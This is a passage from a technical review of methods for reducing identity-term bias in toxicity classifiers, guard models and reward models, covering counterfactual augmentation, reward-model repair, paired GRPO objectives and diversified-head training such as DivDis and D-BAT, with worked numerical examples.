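*NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes text from the training data instead of using counterfactual pairs. It finds the words that most raise a classifier's scores, then uses GPT-3.5 to mark which of them refer to protected characteristics, such as race, religion or disability. The method deletes the marked words, or whole sentences containing them, and the developer retrains the classifier.

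They tested this on the original Detoxify model, a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Of its 400 most influential words, 93 referred to protected characteristics. Deleting words reduced the number to 40 and deleting sentences reduced it to 37, with a similar or slightly higher F1 score. On employees' reviews of their companies, a kind of text the classifier had not trained on, the number fell from 76 to 19 and 16, respectively.

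Replacing the words worked less well than deleting them. When the researchers substituted words with similar meanings, between 51 and 80 protected words remained among the top 400, possibly because the substitutes included new protected words. Deletion left 40, but only 21 of these were among the original 93, so the retrained classifier had partly replaced its old cues with new ones.

Counting influential words is a less direct test than swapping terms. It doesn't show how many harmless texts about a group the classifier flags, though Greco and colleagues did observe fewer false positives overall. The count can also include words that should matter, such as racial slurs, which refer to race but are usually good evidence of abuse. Deleting identity terms removes the target's name, and Kennedy and colleagues found with their Gab data that a classifier without that information missed more hate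 speech. Logit pairing leaves the word in place, so a developer can at least adjust how strongly training discourages the classifier from relying on it.

### Keeping the vocabulary and changing the intent

Guard model developers now build pairs on a much larger scale. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model, released in July 2026, that screens prompts before a language model answers them. Its developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and generated training prompts from them. For each harmful subcategory, they also generated harmless prompts with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, teaching or medical care. The dataset has about 1.26 million prompts.

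This augmentation flips the label while keeping the vocabulary fixed, which avoids the problem in the sexism data. If "malware" appears in both a request to write some and a request to defend against it, the word alone can't determine the label. The developers did the same with language, including prompts in 46 languages in both classes so that the guard would not learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of an attack.

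The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven safety benchmarks, better than open guard models of up to 27 billion parameters. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The version with 4 billion parameters had an F1 score of 92.0 and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* focuses mainly on hazard words, such as those for weapons, fraud and self-harm. Averages over general safety benchmarks can't show how a guard treats each group of people. The same design could work for identity terms, with each pair containing a hateful post and a harmless one that name the same group and share as many other words as possible. If the pairs resemble real arguments, they might also help with argumentative comments, which moderation services often misclassify.

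### Repairing a reward model

Kumar and colleagues augmented the training data for the reward models that had preferred answers beginning "I am a woman." They made three extra copies of each comparison and put randomly chosen identity statements in front of the two answers. They kept the original labels, so the statements could not help predict which answer people preferred.

After this training, a reward model based on Llama 2 7B no longer clearly preferred one gender's statement to another's. Adding statements changed its accuracy much less than before, and without them it agreed with people's preferences about as often as it had before the training. Training with racial statements also made a model less affected by gender statements, though not by as much as training with gender statements did.

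However, the repaired model developed a marked preference for answers with no identity statement. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as an ability to recognise unnecessary information, which is reasonable when the statement adds nothing to legal advice. But if the preference also applied to useful mentions of a group, GRPO would train a generator to leave those out too. A reward model that treats two groups' statements equally may therefore still be unsafe to use, so the test should also include answers that have a reason to name a group.

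Other researchers change the reward model's training objective instead of its data. Demir and colleagues summarise two examples. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues (2025) add a penalty that makes the model's internal representations independent of an irrelevant attribute, such as the demographic terms in the preference data. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi and colleagues (2026) train the reward model under a fairness constraint, such as equalized odds, which requires similar error rates across groups, or counterfactual fairness, which requires similar scores when only the group changes.

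### Comparing two groups' answers under one prompt

Demir and colleagues changed how the generator learns from the reward model, but not the reward model itself. They trained the generator on the same pairs of prompts, which differ only in a person's race or gender. Ordinary GRPO handles the two prompts separately, so it never penalises the generator for answering them differently. The researchers tried four objectives that link the two prompts.

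Response Matching penalises differences between the probabilities that the generator assigns to each next word under the two prompts. It kept individual words similar, but the answers diverged as they grew longer. For example, when a white user asked how to reach a savings goal, one generator trained this way wrote that race had no bearing on the goal and gave a general plan. Its answer for a Black user recommended Black-led financial institutions and churches.

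Reward Symmetrization scores each answer twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other prompt in the pair, with words such as "he" and "she" swapped to fit. The reward is the average of the two scores. An answer that scores well for only one group therefore gets a lower reward than its original score, but the average doesn't penalise the gap between the scores. Scores of 10 and 2 average 6, which is higher than the reward for an answer that scores 5 for both. Generators trained this way sometimes added paragraphs of irrelevant commentary about the person's group.

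Reward Expectation Matching compares the average reward of the answers written for each group and adjusts the training rewards to close the gap. But rewards under different prompts have no common scale. If a generator writes equally good answers for women and men, but the reward model adds 0.24 to every answer under the male prompt, the averages might be 5.00 for women and 5.24 for men. The reward model alone would have created this gap, and training could close it only by making the answers different.

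Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It takes the answers written for men, changes the gendered words, and scores them under the female prompt together with the answers written for women. It then does the reverse under the male prompt. Training minimises

½ × (A − B)² + ½ × (C − D)²

where A and B are the average rewards under the female prompt of the answers written for women and for men, and C and D are the average rewards under the male prompt of the answers written for men and for women. In the example, A and B are both 5.00, and C and D are both 5.24, so there is no penalty. If the generator starts tailoring its answers to men in a way the reward model likes, C might rise to 5.54 while D stays at 5.24. The difference of 0.30 can come only from the answers, and training pushes against it.

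This objective had the best ratings for open-ended answers, and its reward on prompts that mentioned no people was close to that of ordinary GRPO. Its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary comments or disclaimers about the person's group. All four objectives slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. Even with the best objective, the reward model scored the answers written for the group in the prompt 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, a difference that had been close to zero before training. A stronger correction further reduced the gap on yes-or-no decisions but also lowered the quality of the answers.

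### Whether the word list is complete

Most of these methods need a list of identity terms. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022), Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues at LinkedIn note that swapping depends heavily on the list's quality and completeness. They extended their list using word embeddings, which are numerical representations that place words used in similar contexts close together. Training with the longer list reduced the counterfactual gap on two classification tasks.

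Greco and colleagues illustrate how much a short list can miss. A dictionary of 51 identity terms from earlier research matched only 9 of Detoxify's 400 most influential words, while GPT-3.5 marked 93. GPT-3.5 also caught indirect references, such as "headscarf", that are easy to leave out of a list. It probably marked too many, since two experts chose 72 and 66 of the 400, but even 66 is about seven times what the dictionary matched.

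The rules that Demir and colleagues used to swap words also don't cover personal names, which often suggest someone's gender or race.

An incomplete list could still help if training on a few groups improved results for the rest, but the evidence for this is mixed. Kumar and colleagues found a substantial benefit for statements about groups outside the training set, but the statements all had the same form ("I am ..."), which may have made them easy to learn to ignore. Garg and colleagues tested classifiers on unfamiliar terms in ordinary comments and found a small benefit.

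### Whether a swap preserves the label

Swapping identity terms assumes that the original label is still correct for the new text. It often isn't, as when "That's so gay" becomes "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by applying logit pairing only to non-toxic comments, but this restriction had little effect. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, so the classifier had learned to ignore the choice of group there too. The training had made the internal representations of different identity terms nearly the same, so the classifier could barely distinguish the terms and couldn't use the difference when it affected the correct label.

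Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead limited logit pairing to the swaps that passed their GPT-2 filter. They trained BERT on posts from Gab and from Stormfront. The last two columns of the table give the spread of false positive rates across groups on New York Times sentences, measured as a standard deviation:

| Training method | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Spread, Gab | Spread, Stormfront |
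|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.3 | 78.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 |
| Masking | 71.2 | 70.9 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Logit pairing, all swaps in harmless posts | 70.0 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Logit pairing, random words as substitutes | 66.5 | 80.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Logit pairing, plausible swaps only | 73.3 | 82.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Using only plausible swaps preserved accuracy better than masking or using every swap. But swapping in random words evened out false positive rates about as well, so the choice of plausible groups doesn't explain that part of the improvement. Pairing a group's name with a random word may have helped by teaching the classifier that naming any group is not evidence of hate, which swaps between groups can't teach directly.

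The filter also didn't clearly preserve the distinctions it was meant to. On sentences built around stereotypes, where naming another group can change the meaning, the score gap fell by 66% for the Gab classifier and 56% for the Stormfront one, at least as much as on neutral sentences. As in Garg and colleagues' experiment, the training seems to have affected contexts beyond those the researchers intended.

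The right answer to a chatbot prompt depends fairly often on the person's group. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts and judged that 1,737 should get equivalent answers. Another 379 should get different answers, such as those asking for notable female or male filmmakers. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach was acceptable. Requiring equivalent answers for every pair would therefore have been wrong in about 15% of cases and debatable in another 18%.

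The researchers also trained generators on a mixture of prompts, applying the new objectives only to those where the answers should be equivalent. Graders found that the resulting answers adapted well to the person's group when that was appropriate. But on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was to treat groups differently, the generator trained with the best objective did worse than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. The gap on yes-or-no decisions also grew as much as it did under ordinary GRPO.

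### Whether a repaired classifier repairs the generator

The experiments by Dixon and colleagues, Garg and colleagues, and Sen and colleagues tested only classifiers. Kumar and colleagues repaired reward models but didn't train a generator on them. Demir and colleagues trained generators, but with the original reward model, so they tested a better way to use biased scores, not a better reward model. According to their summary, Choi and colleagues come closest to connecting reward model repair to generator training, with a mathematical limit on how much less fair a generator can become when it learns from a constrained reward model. This limit doesn't show how a particular generator will write about a group.

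The formula for the best possible trained generator allows a rough estimate of what a repair could achieve. Suppose a developer sets the reward at 1 minus the toxicity score, with β = 0.1, and treats the average gaps that Garg and colleagues measured as deductions for naming a group:

| Identity terms | Deduction before repair | Odds of a mention multiplied by | Deduction after repair | Odds of a mention multiplied by |
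|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 0.140 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| Not on the list | 0.091 | 0.40 | 0.076 | 0.47 |

The strongest logit pairing would remove nearly all the pressure to avoid listed groups, but for other groups, training the generator would cut the odds of a mention by more than half. The measured gaps are averages that ignore which term scored higher, so the real effects would differ by group and sentence. The gaps also leave out a penalty that all groups share. When a generator's answers are otherwise equally good, GRPO could magnify the small deductions that remain.

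A repaired reward also doesn't undo earlier damage. Suppose an old reward model has already reduced mentions of a group from 10% of responses to 1.5%. If the new model's scores don't depend on mentions, the formula leaves the rate at 1.5%, because training now starts from there. To restore the original rate, the developer would have to retrain a version of the generator from before the biased training.

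## Training several heads to disagree as a remedy

Diversified heads are several output layers on one shared network, trained to fit the same labels while disagreeing on unlabelled text. If the labels fit both the intended rule and the shortcut, one head can learn the rule and another the shortcut, and the developer keeps the better head. This method doesn't require a list of identity terms, whereas counterfactual pairs work mainly for the terms a developer has thought to list.

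An ordinary ensemble also combines several models, but nothing stops them all from learning the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) showed this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In their training data, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. An ensemble of two models got only 34.8% right in its worst group, the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate. Using a few extra labels to pick the better of the two models raised this only to 36.0%, so neither had learned to recognise the birds reliably.

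Even models from different developers can fail on the same texts. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) combined eight language models to classify Civil Comments. Weighting the models for the best average performance gave 56.8% accuracy in the worst group, and a weighting method designed for robustness raised this to 59.7%.

Diversified heads also differ from heads that predict separate kinds of harm, such as insults and threats. The latter learn from different labels, and each can treat the word "Muslim" as evidence of the kind of harm it predicts.

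### How DivDis trains and chooses heads

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses labelled texts, a set of unlabelled texts and, at the end, a few more labels. Training minimises

loss = Σ fit(i) + λ₁ × Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ × Σ balance(i)

where fit(i) is head i's ordinary loss on the labelled texts, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the other two terms. I(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' verdicts on the unlabelled texts, which measures how much one verdict reveals about the other:

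I(i, j) = Σ P(a, b) × ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is head i's verdict, b is head j's, and P(a, b) is the share of unlabelled texts that receive that combination. The sum runs over all combinations and is zero when the verdicts are statistically independent.

Lee and colleagues chose to make the heads' predictions independent because two heads can disagree on every text while using the same feature. Opposite predictions have high mutual information, since each determines the other, so the loss penalizes them.

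A head that gives every unlabelled text the same verdict would also have zero mutual information with any other head. The balance term prevents this by penalising a head whose share of "toxic" verdicts on these texts is far from an expected share, which the developer can take from the labelled data.

To choose a head, the developer has someone label the few unlabelled texts on which the heads' scores differ most (16 by default) and keeps the head that gets the most right. Labelling a random sample also works but takes more labels, because the heads agree on many of the texts.

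### A four-cell example

Suppose a toxicity classifier's training data contains only two kinds of text:

| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | labelled "toxic" | no examples |
| Friendly | no examples | labelled "not toxic" |

A classifier could fit these labels perfectly by flagging texts that are hostile, texts that name a group, texts that meet both conditions, or texts that meet either one. Ordinary training tends to find the simplest rule that works, and spotting a group's name is probably easier than recognising hostility.

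The developer now adds unlabelled text in which all four cells are equally common. It includes friendly mentions, such as "My Muslim neighbours brought us soup", and hostile texts without one, such as "You're a pathetic liar". The mutual information between two heads depends on which rules they have learned:

| Rules the two heads use | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Both flag any mention of a group | 0.69 |
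| One flags hostility, the other flags only hostile mentions | 0.22 |
| One flags only hostile mentions, the other flags anything hostile or with a mention | 0.08 |
| One flags hostility, the other flags any mention | 0 |

Only the last pair reaches zero, so training favours one head that detects hostility and another that detects mentions. The two heads disagree on every text in the two cells that had no labelled examples, so one correct label from either cell shows which head to keep. If the developer labels five randomly chosen texts, at least one will come from those cells 97% of the time.

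Real heads make scattered mistakes, so choosing between them takes more labels. Lee and colleagues prove that the number of random labels needed to pick the best head is at most

m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

where N is the number of heads, δ is the acceptable risk of picking the wrong one, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best two. With two heads, a 5% risk and a difference of 50 percentage points, as in the example, this gives 36 labels. With a difference of 5 points it gives about 3,500. The formula is cautious, but a handful of labels is clearly enough only when the heads have learned very different rules.

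The few labels also have to be right. The method selects the texts on which the heads disagree most, and in this example many of those will be friendly mentions of a group. If annotators wrongly mark them as toxic, the developer will keep the head with the shortcut.

### Results when the shortcut fits every label

On the Waterbirds data, DivDis raised worst-group accuracy to 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble.

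A test on text is closer to the identity-term problem, because the shortcut is also the presence of certain words. In the MultiNLI dataset, a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are more common in contradictions, so a classifier can learn to rely on them. Lee and colleagues removed the training examples that broke this pattern. A classifier trained the ordinary way then got 22.8% right in the worst group, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, while one trained with DivDis got 71.5%.

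Lee and colleagues did not test toxicity classifiers, which can learn from many cues besides identity terms, including profanity and length. Two heads could disagree about profanity while both still relied on identity terms. One of their image tests illustrates this difficulty, using pictures that each combined four smaller images, any of which was enough to predict the label. With two heads, the better head's accuracy on the hardest of the four images was 51.5%, barely above chance. With four heads, the best head's accuracy was only 53.4%.

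### D-BAT trains models to give opposite verdicts

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another instead of several heads on a shared network. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second also fits the labels, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled text:

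penalty = −ln [p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' toxicity scores. If both give a text 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.20. The developer can then average the models or use a few labels to select one.

The difference between independent and opposite verdicts matters when the unlabelled text contains only friendly texts with a mention and hostile texts without one. A hostility detector and a mention detector then always give opposite verdicts. D-BAT rewards opposite verdicts, but DivDis minimises mutual information, which is at its maximum here, so its training pushes the heads away from the pair the developer wants. Pagliardini and colleagues reproduced this problem in a simple two-feature test. When the first model relied on one feature, minimising mutual information favoured a second model that mixed both features, while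 maximising disagreement favoured one that used only the other feature.

D-BAT works less well when the unlabelled data also includes hostile texts that mention an identity group and friendly texts that don't. The intended rule and the shortcut both classify these texts correctly, but the penalty still pushes the second model to disagree with the first, which can make the second model misclassify them.

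### Success depends on the unlabelled text

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the share of unlabelled examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. D-BAT worked best when the share was 0%, and DivDis when it was 50%. Accuracy on a set of combined images fell by up to 30 percentage points when the share moved away from the best value. As the share approaches 100%, the shortcut and the correct rule become indistinguishable on the unlabelled data, and neither method can work.

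Ordinary comments are a poor choice by this standard. In the earlier worked example of 100,000 comments, the rule "flag anything with the term" is right for about 90%, mostly because it correctly passes benign comments that don't contain the term. A developer could search for the term and collect equal numbers of comments with and without it, but the rule would still be right for about 76%. To balance hostile and friendly comments as well, the developer would need to know which are hostile, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

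General web text, of which 1% is toxic in that example, would bring the share down to about 56% after the same search. That is close to the best value for DivDis, though hostile texts without the term would be very rare. But web pages don't look like comments, and Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails when it is easier to tell the labelled data from the unlabelled data than to learn a new feature. A second model could keep the shortcut for comments and reverse its predictions on anything that looks like a web page.

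Benoit and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on the choice of network. On two image datasets, the best combination of architecture and prior training beat the next best by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both. Adding heads did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, DivDis's worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, even though the researchers always counted the best head. They also prove that a large set of rules can fit the labels and disagree with one another on at least half of the unlabelled data without any of them beating chance. Disagreement therefore helps only if the network already tends to learn the right kind of rule. These experiments used images, so the effects may differ in size for text.

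### Why Civil Comments is a different problem

DivDis was built for data in which the shortcut fits every label. The labelled data in Civil Comments include both toxic and non-toxic comments, with and without a group mention. Only 14.9% of the comments that mention a group are toxic, so a head that flagged every mention would be wrong on about 85% of them. Lee and colleagues say the heads in DivDis won't diverge if only one rule can achieve a low loss.

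In its developers' own tests, DivDis helped less when the correlation was partial. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 94% of the people labelled blond are women, and compared DivDis with Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, and Just Train Twice had 81.1%. However, the settings for Just Train Twice had been chosen using the group label of each validation example. Without those labels, its accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis may therefore still be useful to a developer who doesn't know which texts mention which groups.

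The labels in hate speech data can also fit a subtler shortcut than "flag every mention". Kennedy and colleagues' two classifiers had nearly the same F1 score on Gab posts but behaved very differently on news articles. Diversified heads might learn both rules, but the unlabelled data would have to include enough of the few texts on which the rules differ.

### A test of diverse heads on Civil Comments

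*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method on Civil Comments. The method trains BERT normally, freezes it, and replaces its last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier stores two prototypes, which are typical positions for toxic and non-toxic comments in BERT's internal representation, and gives a new comment the label of the closer one. A penalty keeps prototypes for the same label from resembling one another, and each classifier learns from a different random sample. The method averages the 15 results and uses no unlabelled text.

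The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of several alternatives. "Group labels" record which groups a comment mentions.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.2% |
| Ordinary training, last layer retrained with classes balanced | none | 67.8% |
| Ordinary training, diverse prototypes | none | 69.9% |
| Longer training | none | 69.4% |
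| Longer training, diverse prototypes | none | 68.9% |
| Last layer retrained with groups balanced | validation data | 70.1% |
| Longer training, diverse prototypes | validation data | 70.8% |
| Ordinary training, diverse prototypes | validation data | 71.5% |
| Whole network trained with groups reweighted | training and validation data | 72.0% |

Diverse prototypes added 6.7 points to ordinary training, but retraining the last layer with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments added 4.6. Training BERT for longer gave almost all of the improvement without any new heads, and adding the prototypes to that version made no clear difference. To and colleagues describe their gains as consistent across starting networks, but Civil Comments without group labels is an exception.

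Worst-group accuracy is also only an indirect measure of the shortcut. The worst group may consist of toxic comments that the classifier misses, so higher worst-group accuracy doesn't necessarily mean fewer false positives on harmless mentions of identity terms.

### Rebalancing, retraining and bias-only models

Rebalancing gives each combination of label and group mention the same total weight in training. In the worked example, 180 benign comments contain the term and 89,820 don't, so each comment with the term would count about 500 times as much as a benign comment without it. The term would then no longer predict the label, but the classifier would depend heavily on those 180 comments, including any that annotators mislabelled. The 72.0% in the table comes from this kind of method, and its lead over the alternatives is within the variation between training runs.

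Last-layer retraining applies the same idea to the last layer alone, which the developer refits on held-out comments with equal numbers from each combination. Izmailov and colleagues found that after this step, networks trained with special robustness methods beat ordinary ones by no more than 1 or 2 points on any of their datasets, including Civil Comments. A developer who has group labels for a modest set of comments can therefore get most of the available benefit by retraining only the last layer.

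Another option is to add a penalty during training. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares the average loss on texts that have the same label but a different misleading attribute. If harmless comments have an average loss of 1.0 when they mention a group and 0.1 when they don't, the method adds the gap of 0.9 to the training loss. It assumes that every combination of label and attribute occurs in the training data, so it suits Civil Comments but not the four-cell example, where two combinations are missing.

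A bias-only ensemble trains the classifier alongside a simple model meant to capture the shortcut, and the developer discards the simple model after training. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes training a simple model on only suspect features, such as counts of listed words, together with a full RoBERTa classifier that receives the whole tweet. The simple model accounts for whatever the listed words can predict, which encourages the full classifier to learn from the rest of the text. The researchers had to drop the simple models based only on identity terms because they were too inaccurate. When an identity term predicts toxicity only weakly, the simple model can capture little from it, but a full classifier may still rely on the term in combination with other words.

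### Reward models that avoid misleading features

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal by other means in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors produce each text, some relevant to people's preferences and others misleading. They prove that a model can recover the relevant factors from data under these assumptions, and they train the reward model on those factors alone. They list discrimination, along with response length and flattery, among the biases that reward models pick up.

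*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses unlabelled text, as DivDis does, but trains a single reward model to represent labelled and unlabelled text similarly. In one test, the model had to find the odd item among five foods. In the labelled sets, the other four items always came from the same category, such as fruit, so "choose whatever isn't fruit" always worked. An ordinary reward model learned that rule and did about as well as guessing on sets built around other categories. The invariant model learned to find the odd item.

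Making representations of the labelled and unlabelled texts look alike would not necessarily remove an identity-term shortcut. In the four-cell example, half of the texts in each set name a group and half are hostile, so a reward model that uses only mentions can still have matching representations. Pagliardini and colleagues make the same objection with coloured digits, where a classifier that uses only colour can still be invariant. Disagreeing heads would at least make both rules available, and the developer could choose between them by comparing a friendly response that names a group with a rude one that doesn't.

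### Combining the heads can restore the shortcut

A developer who has trained several heads may be tempted to use them all. In the four-cell example, this undoes the benefit:

| Text | Hostility head | Mention head | Flag if either flags | Flag if both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, names a group | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Hostile, names no group | flag | pass | flag | pass |
| Friendly, names a group | pass | flag | flag | pass |
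| Friendly, names no group | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Flagging a text whenever either head flags it blocks every friendly mention of a group. This can be worse than using an ordinary classifier, which might have relied only partly on mentions, because the training has deliberately produced a head that relies only on them. Requiring both heads to flag a text avoids these false positives but lets through all the abuse that names no group.

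The same problem arises with rewards. Taking the lowest score from several heads is a natural precaution against a generator that learns to exploit one head's mistakes. Suppose the hostility head gives every harmless response a reward of 0.9, while the mention head gives 0.9 to those without a mention and 0.7 to those with one. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best possible trained generator gives these results:

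| Reward used | No mention | Mention | Mention rate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the two | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.5% |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.9% |
| Hostility head only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

Averaging halves the deduction, but mentions still fall by more than half. It may not help at all in GRPO, where a small deduction can have as much effect as a large one if the responses are otherwise equally good.

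The developer therefore has to choose one head before using it as a filter or reward. The rejected head can still help find texts for people to label, because the texts on which the two heads disagree are the most likely to expose a mistake. If a site instead holds all such texts for review, harmless posts that name a group will take longer to appear than others.
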